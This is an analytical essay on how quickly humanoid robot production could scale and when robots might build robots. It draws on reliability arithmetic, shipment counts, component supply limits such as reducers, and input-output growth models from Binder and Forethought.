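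*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* says some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection in places where they interact only with objects and other machines. This judgement may be generous, because it is based on a chart adapted from Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids. The review also says other kinds of robot are often more effective at repetitive assembly. Airbus, which agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2 humanoids for aircraft assembly, says the work is in an "early concept testing phase".

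Speed estimates also leave out how often the robot fails. Demonstrations help little here, because establishing a low failure rate takes many trials. A robot with a true success rate of only 86% would still push in a connector 20 times without a mistake in about one of every 20 tests, since 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 20 perfect trials rule out only success rates below about 86%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% would take about 3,000 successes in a row, or 50 hours at one attempt a minute, which is a long test for a research laboratory but not for a factory. The robot would also need to succeed with new parts, in changing light, and without a person straightening the connector between attempts.

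Training data has the same weakness. RoboMIND, an open Chinese collection of robot recordings, contains more than 300,000 movements from 700 industrial tasks, according to Rzeczpospolita, or an average of about 430 per task. If they are spread evenly and a particular fault happens once in 1,000 attempts, about two-thirds of the tasks would have no example of it. Robots can learn about rare faults by practising, in simulation or at work, but they can't learn much about them from a collection of this size alone.

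### Reliability over a hundred steps

Factories often want robots to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows less than four and a half minutes of downtime a month for a robot meant to run continuously. At 99%, the robot would be out of action for about 7.3 hours a month.

Stoppages are worse when machines depend on each other. If robots staffed all 24 stages of the Foshan line, each with 99% uptime, and a stoppage at any stage halted the rest, the line would run only 79% of the time (0.99^24), assuming the stoppages were independent. It would lose about 156 hours a month. With 99.99% uptime at each stage, it would lose less than two hours. Engineers can reduce the effect by keeping spare half-finished robots between stages, so that a short stop at one stage doesn't halt the others.

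A robot can also make mistakes while it is running. If an assembly has 100 independent steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*^100.

| Success per step | Assemblies with no mistake | Average mistakes per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

A robot that does each step correctly 95% of the time would almost never assemble a whole humanoid unaided, because the job takes more than 100 steps. If a humanoid has 2,000 screws, a 99.9% success rate per screw would leave only 14% of robots without a fault. Raising that share to 98% would require a success rate of 99.999% per screw. This helps explain why UBTECH gave the screws to special-purpose stations that measure every one.

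Retries greatly increase the share of assemblies that succeed. Suppose the robot notices each mistake and gets one more attempt with the same chance of success. A step with a 95% success rate then fails only when both attempts fail, one time in 400, and 78% of assemblies get through all 100 steps. With a 99% success rate, a step fails one time in 10,000, and 99% of assemblies get through. So noticing mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. But some mistakes, such as a stripped thread, can't be fixed by trying again, and a loose connector may go unnoticed until the finished robot is at a customer's site.

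Assembly lines staffed by people produce faulty robots too. DonanımHaber reports that more than 80% of Figure's robots passed end-of-line testing on the first attempt, after the company had added over 50 checks along the line. If assembly had 100 equally difficult steps and caused all the failures, an 80% pass rate would mean that each step succeeded about 99.8% of the time. The first robots to work on the line would have to do roughly that well to avoid adding to the rework.

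Less reliable robots could still save labour if people corrected their mistakes. Suppose an assembly has 100 steps that each take a person one minute, and correcting a robot's mistake takes five minutes. A robot that gets 99% of steps right needs about one correction per assembly, so it saves 95 of the 100 minutes. At 95%, it needs about five corrections and saves 75 minutes, although it hardly ever completes an assembly alone. The saving is smaller if the person has to wait for the next mistake, so the company would want one worker to look after many robots.

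This is why onset could come well before robots work without supervision. Lee's example is Waymo, which needed years to remove its last few failures. That example is a better guide to when a factory can run without people than to when robots will start to save a lot of labour there.

### What onset would look like

The best single measure would be the hours of human labour needed to build each robot, counted across the whole supply chain. A single cut in those hours would raise output only once. For a workforce of fixed size to add ten percentage points to growth every year, the hours would have to keep falling by about 9% a year, for example from 100 to 91, then 83, 75 and 68.

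The fall in labour hours also has to come from robots doing the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company reports a drop from 100 hours to 60. Simpler moulded parts saved 25 of those 40 hours. Another ten moved to a supplier's workers when the company started buying finished actuators. Robots on the assembly line saved the remaining five. The company could truthfully announce that labour had fallen by 40% in a factory where robots build robots, even though the robots accounted for only an eighth of the fall.

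Production figures alone can be misread as evidence that robots are building robots. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of consumer robots, doubled its cumulative output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks. A company executive credited its manufacturing process, quality control and suppliers. Growth that fast usually means a new product has just gone on sale, and it can happen with people doing all the assembly.

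Several other observations would be more informative:

- Robot makers and their suppliers keep a growing share of the robots they produce, and use them for assembly and machining as well as for carrying.
- Plants increase their output for several years without hiring, while the design of the robot and the share of parts they buy stay about the same.
- One worker looks after more and more robot stations, and the time between calls for help grows from minutes to shifts.
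- Makers of reducers, motors and bearings report the same changes as the assembly plants. Without them, the saving would stop at a small part of the work.
- Output drops sharply when the robots stop. If the Cruzrs at Liuzhou broke down tomorrow, people with forklifts could probably take over. Once replacing the robots for a week would take thousands of extra workers, the robots will be doing a large part of the production.

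UBTECH could answer much of the question about its own plant by publishing the labour hours needed to build a Walker S2 today, then publishing the figure again in a year and saying which hours the robots had saved.

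## Parts and factories as limits on growth

People still do most of the work in robot factories, so people will have to build the first large stock of robots too. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast people could build it if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. Demand would then be almost unlimited and money would be no obstacle, but ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would still run everything. Denain and Rivière look at how fast production has grown in the past, including in wartime, and then at what factories and parts suppliers could support.

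### Output in 2026

If humanoid output doubled every six months from the 16,000 made in 2025, it would reach 64,000 in 2026. It will probably fall a little short. The market research firm Counterpoint puts shipments at more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, and yearly production would have a doubling time of just under seven months.

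These counts are rough. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) agrees with Denain and Rivière about 2025, but TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) gives about 13,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives a figure of 14,400 for Chinese makers, about eight in ten of the world's total, which implies a total of about 18,000. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide counts of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

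Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each firm defines a humanoid. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives UBTECH 4.4% of the market, or a little under 1,000 robots. It therefore seems to exclude nearly all the small robots among the 16,123 that UBTECH reported selling.

In the first half of the year, only 13% of these machines, or roughly 2,900, went to manufacturing, and 5% went to warehouses. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and a Counterpoint analyst told IT之家 that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In January, Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027, a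 share that now looks very hard to reach.

Analysts who assume ordinary demand expect growth to slow. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030, and GDN Online (2026) reports a similar forecast of half a million from Smart Analytics Global. From a start of 54,000 in 2026, yearly production would double about every 15 months, and factories would make about 1.1 million humanoids in total from 2026 through 2030. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected much higher sales of 3.47 million before 2031 for household tasks alone, down from 4.7 million in an earlier round that closed in November 2024.

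### What wars did to production

Denain and Rivière estimate the effect of a sudden jump in demand by comparing how fast production of several goods grew before and after a shock. A yearly multiplier of 1.25 means output grew 25% a year. The last column divides the multiplier after the shock by the one before.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
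| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The paper's range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Excluding rubber is easy to justify because the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, since a drone, with its motors, battery and electronics, is the product in the table most like a robot. However, drone makers started in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year without purpose-built factories.

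A yearly multiplier *m* converts to a doubling time for yearly production with the formula

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *m*

Production of robotic arms doubles in about eight years, which is an annual multiplier of 1.09. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives an annual multiplier of 1.5 to 2.4, or a doubling time of roughly 10 to 20 months. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots together, and five to eight months for four-legged robots.

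For humanoids, they suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year and growth in output has slowed to a doubling every nine months. The 2026 figures fit that starting point well. The third-quarter figure of 16,000 is equivalent to 64,000 a year. That rate would have to double only about every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

Doubling every nine months multiplies production by 2.5 each year, and the shock would raise that multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, production would be 44 to 170 times as high, or about 9 to 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million in the report. To reach the top of this range, output would have to grow 5.5-fold three years running. Nothing in the table grew that fast, including the tanks and rubber that the US government ordered in wartime. Denain and Rivière point out that machines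 able to replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any of these goods, so companies would have stronger reasons to overcome each obstacle. But companies would lack a wartime government's power to redirect whole industries.

### Building the factories

Setting up the production line takes much of the effort of building a factory. Engineers must install and test precision equipment and work out the process, and new workers need training. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries they expect two years or more, unless a company converts an existing car plant. After a shock at the end of 2027, output could therefore hardly rise above its previous trend before the second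 half of 2028.

One estimate of how many factories the world would need starts with RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid plant, which has 70,000 square feet of floor and a target of 10,000 robots a year. The estimate uses 6,000 instead because the target is probably overstated, which gives 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this density is based on a reduced target, not actual output, but car factories reach a similar density of about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. At 0.09, making ten million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

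Building those plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. At 2,000 working hours a year, the running staff would spend 8 to 24 hours on each robot. RoboFab's own plan is much less efficient, with 500 staff making 6,000 robots a year, or about 170 hours per robot. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take more than 800,000 workers. A large manufacturing country could still find that many people, particularly since most of the jobs don't require advanced skills and workers could train while the plants were being built. Assembly labour is therefore unlikely to stop the first ramp-up, although none of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

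### Counting the parts

For each component, Denain and Rivière divide the world's current output by the number that one robot needs:

ceiling on robots per year = world output of the part / number per robot

The part in shortest supply limits how many humanoids can be built. Most parts are plentiful. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them, and bearings, batteries and wiring are just as abundant. Torque sensors, which measure the force at a joint, and high-resolution encoders, which measure its position, would each be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion, would be enough for 1.5 million, and servo motors for about 4.5 million.

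Reducers are the scarcest parts. A humanoid needs 20 to 40, depending on the design. The table's figure of 12 strain wave reducers per robot follows from the other two numbers in that row.

| Reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other joints under heavy load | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
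| Strain wave, also called harmonic drive | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Half a million humanoids is about 30 times the output of 2025, but almost exactly what IDC expects for 2030. Humanoid makers can't have the whole supply of reducers, so production would have to grow to meet even the cautious forecasts. The 570,000 industrial arms made each year, at six joints each, use about 3.4 million reducers. If arm makers and other customers kept half of the cycloidal reducers, the ceiling on humanoids would fall from 500,000 to 250,000.

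Part counts also depend on the robot's design. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and companies seldom publish supply figures. Denain and Rivière's list describes a cheap to mid-range humanoid without very dexterous hands. They estimate that the current version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and think hands that complex could increase the number of reducers per robot threefold or more. Other hand designs need fewer actuators. An executive at Leili, a Chinese motor maker, told Global Times that a hand with tendon-driven fingers takes 15 or 16 motors.

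The next table adds hand reducers to the basic robot's 22, assuming all are strain wave reducers and every finger motor needs one.

| Hands | Extra reducers per robot | Strain wave reducers per robot | Humanoids a year at present output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple grippers | 0 | 12 | 500,000, limited by the other two types |
| 15 motors in each hand | 30 | 42 | About 290,000 |
| Three times as many reducers in total | 44 | 56 | About 210,000 |
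| 50 motors in each hand | 100 | 112 | About 110,000 |

The actual drop could be smaller, because some fingers use other kinds of gearing, or larger, because existing plants may be unable to make reducers small enough for fingers. Simple grippers may be able to do most of the work in robot factories, in which case the early stages of the production loop could avoid the problem by using robots without elaborate hands.

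### How fast the parts supply could grow

Reducer makers need only micrometre tolerances and no clean rooms, so they can expand much more easily than chipmakers. Based on current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to assume that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year. Building 15 million would also require 12 times today's supply of torque sensors and encoders, if the published output figures are right, but Denain and Rivière suspect those figures are too low.

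They expect Chinese companies to lead the expansion because those companies accept lower profits and are close to their customers. Rivière also writes forecasting questions on Metaculus as exmateriae (Metaculus, *Laborers and Movers*). The October 2026 forecasts in *Questions by exmateriae* put Chinese makers' share of the world's high-precision reducer shipments at 67% by the end of 2030, though only 11 people had forecast.

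Suppliers have started to respond, though on a small scale. Dechang, one of the vacuum-cleaner motor makers that moved into robot hands, is delivering only small batches so far, according to Global Times. Leili's sales of robot parts grew by 115% in the first half of 2026 but were still only 0.77% of its revenue. They also grew more slowly than humanoid shipments, which nearly quadrupled over the same period, although falling prices could explain some of the gap. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most critical and expensive parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production.

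Cheap Chinese parts would let everyone build more robots as long as trade stayed open, but they could also drive other parts makers out of business. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* reports that DJI, a Chinese drone maker, undercut every other major drone company soon after entering Western markets, and that GoPro blamed poor margins when it abandoned its own drone. If Chinese firms drove out other reducer makers in the same way, China's export rules could hold up humanoid production almost everywhere.

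### After a shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière consider the limits from both factories and parts, and reach lower figures than the historical cases alone suggest. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, leaving about two years of fast production. The last two columns compare their figures with the 200,000 a year they assume for the end of 2027.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Their judgement | Growth in three years | Doubling time of yearly production |
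|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 7.5- to 15-fold | 12 to 9 months |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule | 25- to 50-fold | 8 to 6 months |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands | More than 75-fold | Less than 6 months |

If output kept doubling every nine months without a shock, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, so the first row doesn't require production to speed up. Denain and Rivière are therefore confident only that factories and suppliers could sustain the earlier growth rate. Faster growth depends on reducers.

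The end of 2027 is an example date, and robots may well not be ready by then. For most manual jobs, a robot would need to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, and Epoch AI finds that developers rarely demonstrate this. Metaculus forecasters don't expect robots on the market to build a personal computer on their own until February 2030, though that is six months sooner than their June forecast. Investment could come before the robots are ready, since the same forecasters see a 60% chance that an organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

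If the shock came in 2027, the world would probably have enough robots by the end of 2030 to start the production loop. Suppose, as in the invented example, that each robot takes 100 hours of human labour across the whole supply chain. Building ten million robots a year would then take a billion hours, the work of 500,000 people. According to Epoch AI, robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do the same work. At that speed, a robot running 20 hours a day, 350 days a year, would do the equivalent of 700 to 2,300 hours of human work a year. Between 430,000 and 1.4 million robots could therefore supply all the labour, provided they had the skills. In the middle row of the table, factories would have made a few million robots by the end of 2030.

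Without a shock, the 1.1 million humanoids IDC forecasts would be barely enough, and most of them might be greeting visitors in theme parks rather than working in factories. But the growth rate could rise without robots supplying all the labour, and fixed robot arms could do much of the work. The robots' limited skills look like a bigger obstacle than their number.

### Which limits robots could ease

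Denain and Rivière expect capable robots to help by assembling other robots, building factories faster, making components, and generating data to train better robots. How much this would shorten their timelines depends on whether the robots' labour goes to the steps that limit production.

| Limit | Could robots ease it? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly labour | Yes, and probably first | Little, but this was never the tightest limit |
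| Factory construction | Partly | Waiting for equipment, testing the line |
| Reducers | Yes, once robots can tend and build machine tools | The supply of grinding machines |
| Chips | Not soon | Clean rooms, specialised equipment, engineers' unwritten knowledge |
| Magnets | Not soon | Refining capacity and export limits |
| Mines | Late | Remote sites, time to open new ones |
| Permits | Hardly at all | Decisions by officials and courts |

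Assembly is the natural place to start using robots, but Denain and Rivière's staffing figures imply that this would save only 8 to 24 hours of labor per robot. Automating assembly would make robots cheaper and let a plant run at night, but the plant still couldn't make more robots than it has reducers for.

Faster construction would help more, since each wave of production has to wait for its factories. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant takes eight months to build, five for site work and three waiting for machines. Robots that halved the site work by working through the night would cut the total to five and a half months. To go below three, the machine makers would have to speed up as well. Robots may also arrive late for this job, because forecasters on exmateriae's list don't expect them to build even a small house on their own until August 2032. Chinese crews already finish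 factories in six to nine months without such robots, so much of the extra time in the West probably has other causes.

Robot labour could make the most difference in the production of reducers. Machine tools already cut and grind the gears, while people load the machines, set them up, measure the results and make repairs. If a plant ran its grinders for 16 hours a day because it couldn't staff a night shift, robots could keep them running for 24 and raise output by half. After that, robots could raise output further only by helping to make more grinders.

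Humanoids may not be the best choice for that work. *Toward deep automation* argues that machines can make more machines without large numbers of robots building robots, and calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing factory workers cartoonish. In a reducer plant, a new grinder with a fixed arm to feed it would probably add more output than a humanoid working at an old grinder. The arm would also need fewer reducers, about six compared with at least 20 for a humanoid.

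Extra workers would help much less with making chips. Machines probably already do most of the routine physical work in a chip plant, as Lee argued, and a new plant needs clean rooms and equipment precise to nanometres. Robot makers would also have to compete with data centres for the processors that every humanoid needs. AI might design better chips or find faults sooner, but robots on the factory floor would contribute little to either.

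Denain and Rivière list finished parts but give no limit for magnets or ore, so a shortage of either could hold production below their figure of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. When Chinese export limits on rare-earth magnets reportedly delayed Optimus, more labour in Tesla's factory wouldn't have helped. Other countries could open mines and refineries, and robots could eventually work in them. But robots would probably reach mining late, and a new mine needs permits before digging can start.

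## How fast robot numbers could double

Once robots do most of the work of making robots, the speed of the loop depends on how much the existing robots and machines can add to their own number each year. The simplest model assumes that they always add the same fraction, *g*. The stock then grows exponentially:

stock after *t* years = starting stock × e^(*gt*)

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69 / *g*

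A growth rate of 0.69 a year doubles the stock in one year, and a rate of 0.35 doubles it in two. A rate of 0.69 adds 100% in a year rather than 69% because new robots start contributing in the year they are made. While the growth rate *g* stays constant, yearly production doubles in the same time as the stock.

### Labour is not the slow step

Suppose, to use invented figures, that making a robot takes 500 hours of human labour across the whole supply chain, and that a robot does 2,000 hours' worth of human work a year, about as much as one full-time employee. Each robot could then supply the labour for four new robots a year. If making robots required only labour, their number would double in 0.69/4 years, or about nine weeks.

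Robots also need factories to make more robots. American manufacturing in 2022 used about $2 of buildings and machines for every dollar of value it added, according to Forethought's figures. At that ratio, making four $30,000 robots a year takes about $250,000 of buildings and machines, more than eight times the cost of the robot doing the work. Robots have to build those too, so how fast robot numbers can double depends mainly on how fast factories and machinery can produce more factories and machinery.

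Economic theory also implies a finite maximum growth rate, even in an economy where wages are zero and robots produce robots. In *Even if workers could live on air*, Vienneau (2014) shows that this maximum depends on how much of each good it takes to make the others.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder has estimated that maximum for the United States. His August 2026 article summarises a longer technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), based on input-output tables. These tables record what every industry buys from every other, so the entries for aluminium smelting show how much ore, electricity and machining went into the metal. The latest full set describes 2017. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

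The calculation has five steps:

1. For each industry, find how many dollars of each good it uses up to produce a dollar of output. The article counts 402 industries, and the technical series uses the 398 that it can match to a product.
2. Find how many dollars' worth of buildings and equipment the industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace the workers. A $30,000 robot body that runs day and night stands in for about four full-time employees, and every job also needs computing from a data centre.
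4. Set household consumption and foreign trade to zero, so that everything industry doesn't use up goes into new capacity.
5. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest when all of them grow at the same rate.

The last step uses von Neumann's growth model. In a slightly simplified form, it is

(*I* − *A*)*x* = (*g* + *δ*)*Bx*

- *x* lists the yearly output of every industry in dollars.
- *A* is the table of inputs. Each entry gives the dollars of one good that an industry uses up per dollar of its output.
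- *B* is the table of capital. Each entry gives the dollars' worth of one good that an industry must own, as buildings or equipment, per dollar of yearly output.
- *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged.
- *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year.
- *g* is the growth rate.

The left side is what remains of each good after all industries have used their inputs, and the right side is what industries need to expand and to replace worn-out capital. If all industries depend on each other, only one value of *g*, the maximum growth rate, allows every output in *x* to be positive. *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the single *δ* with a separate rate for each type of capital, because equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures only 2 to 4%.

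An invented economy with one product shows how the equation works. Suppose the product serves as both material and machine. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units and requires 0.6 units of capital, of which 8% wears out every year. Then

1 − 0.5 = (*g* + 0.08) × 0.6

*g* = 0.5/0.6 − 0.08 ≈ 0.75

and output doubles in about 11 months. If people consumed four-fifths of the half unit left over, only 0.1 units would remain for investment. The growth rate would fall to 0.1/0.6 − 0.08, or about 0.087, and doubling would take eight years with exactly the same machines.

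Reinvestment also explains most of the gap between Binder's result and growth today. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. If robots could staff new factories, nearly all output could go into further growth.

With 2017 production methods, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output in about a year. With construction delays it would take well under two years, and 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time at today's costs would be closer to two years than to one. The technical series adds the complications one after another:

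| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants run as now | Doubling time, plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Average delays of one month for equipment and six for structures | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
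| People consume enough to roughly halve the growth rate | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The 20-month figure apparently leaves out the delays and the costlier mining, so a doubling time of two to three years is a fairer summary if people take a large share of the output.

Labour isn't the main limit, since making it completely free saves only about a month (first two rows). In the fastest-growing version of the economy, robot factories account for 1.4% of output, compared with 17% for machinery and almost 20% for construction. In Binder's tables, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1 when robot bodies are ten times as expensive and each worker needs ten times as much computing. These results don't support his article's claim that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly.

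### Getting there from today's economy

The existing economy couldn't start growing at that rate, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Machinery is only about 1% of American output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift toward machinery in its second part, where a planner chooses which industries to expand while living standards stay at today's level.

Machinery and metals double within months because they start small and the planner can send them a large share of investment. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. With plants running as they do now, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again. Running every plant round the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but half-year construction delays bring it back up to about four years.

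Converting old capital would save only a few months, even if it were very successful. The United States has about $50 trillion in fixed assets, but much of this is housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which people are still using.

A simpler model shows why the wait isn't much longer. Suppose investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If *v* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, then

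time to double total output = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*) / *g*

Binder gets about five years if *s* is 13%, roughly the share that now goes into physical capital, and about twelve years if it is 0.1%. Investing less than a hundredth as much adds only seven years because the automated sector eventually funds nearly all its own growth.

Robot numbers follow a different path from total output. In the round-the-clock version of the model, they pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. If we assume, purely for illustration, that there were 100,000 capable robots at the start, reaching 20 million in four years would take between seven and eight doublings, or one about every six months. After that, the number of robots doubles roughly once a year. Robot numbers could therefore double fastest at the beginning, when robots are a tiny part of the economy and can use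 steel and electricity produced by the rest of it. Growth in the early years is roughly in line with Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures for component supply.

The planner has an advantage over real investors because it knows from the first day which industries will run short, and its robots can already do every job. On the other hand, the model starts from today's economy, while companies would probably have built many robots and machine tools before full automation was possible.

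### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's model, by Davidson and Hadshar, also covers the period before robots can do all the work. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising each person. In the second, robots take over the physical work and factories can build more factories without people. In the third, very small machines build things nearly as fast as physics allows.

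Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage to raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance makes each worker about twice as productive, better organisation makes firms about three times as productive, and office workers who switch to manual jobs double the manual workforce. These gains multiply to 12, which they round down to 10.

A tenfold gain looks too high for work that depends on machines. Doubling the workers at a furnace doesn't double its output. In Binder's data, running every plant round the clock raises the maximum growth rate by only about 40%. The estimated gain from better organisation also seems high. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a plant in the top tenth of its industry gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could supply, such as management and research.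 A tenfold gain is more believable for jobs that use few machines, such as repairs and some building work.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot stock in two ways. One compares the value of factories with what they produce. Manufacturing has about $2 of capital per dollar of annual value added, so it needs about two years to produce as much as its capital is worth. They think AI control could shorten this by a factor of two to four and construction delays would lengthen it a little, so they settle on a year or less. If new capital started producing immediately, compounding alone would reduce the two years to about 1.4.

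The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid would take to earn enough to pay for another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for another in five months.

But the $100,000 covers only a short part of a factory's life. If accountants normally spread the cost of a plant over ten years, and the robot population has to double in one, the plant's cost per robot rises tenfold. Building plants in a hurry also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years for these reasons, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight.

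Both methods point to a doubling time of about a year, although the appendix's closing estimate is "a few years". Binder's result isn't independent support, because Forethought credits him and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both approaches rest on American figures for the value of capital and what it produces. Their agreement mainly shows that the arithmetic holds up when done in more detail.

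### How much the growth could accelerate

In Forethought's model, robots also get cheaper as factories make more of them. If a robot becomes twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles. Drawing on learning rates from other industries (the pattern behind Wright's law), Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before this happens. If the number of doublings required is *k* and the first doubling takes *T* years, the length of each later doubling is approximately

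*T* × 2^(−*n*/*k*) after *n* doublings

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| Growth rate never rises | 10 years | 1 year |

Ten doublings multiply the number of robots by about a thousand. The acceleration makes the later doublings much shorter, but it reduces the total time only moderately unless *k* is close to 1. Taken literally, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 4.8 years if *k* is 3, so something must eventually stop the acceleration.

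The evidence for the value of *k* is weak. Forethought has no trustworthy data for robots, and the one published figure comes from an investment firm that doesn't release its raw data. A reader of Forethought's note suggested that *k* should be lower for a superintelligence, which would learn more from each batch of robots. But *k* could also rise, because engineers usually make the easy improvements first. If each further saving takes more research than the last, growth would move towards the bottom row of the table. Binder's one-year doubling avoids this problem because it assumes no research.

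A bigger problem is that cheaper robots alone wouldn't double the growth rate. In Binder's calculation, free robots and free computing raise it only from 0.56 to 0.61. Forethought's acceleration would require lathes, power stations and factory buildings to get cheaper at a similar pace, but those industries have had much longer to find savings. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of capital with a poor learning rate could hold back the rest.

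Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a one-product economy to show this. If *a* is the growth rate without delays and new capital takes *τ* years to start working, the actual growth rate satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*)

A half-year delay lengthens an economy's doubling time from 11 months to about 15. Making its capital ten times as productive would cut the doubling time to 1.1 months without the delay. With the delay, it would fall only to 3.6 months, making growth about four times as fast.

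Binder estimates that redesigning production around robots, using methods that already exist or once did, would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Industry could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. It could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because designing a machine to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy will be a thousand times as large after ten. Some older methods might return, since a steel mill from 1947 needs more labour than a modern one but less machinery. Binder is most confident about removing the offices. Doing that and speeding up construction, without the other changes, would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months.

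### The shortest possible doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate from animals that the doubling time could eventually fall as low as days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that things with brains can be produced that quickly. They also estimate that the Earth could support about 100 trillion robots if these used 5% of its sunlight and each needed as much power as a human body. Reaching that number from 100,000 robots would take 30 doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year.

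Another Forethought reader objected that a solar panel must first generate as much energy as went into making it. An economy that runs on solar power can't double faster than its power supply. Electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to pay back its own capital in an electrified version of today's economy, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

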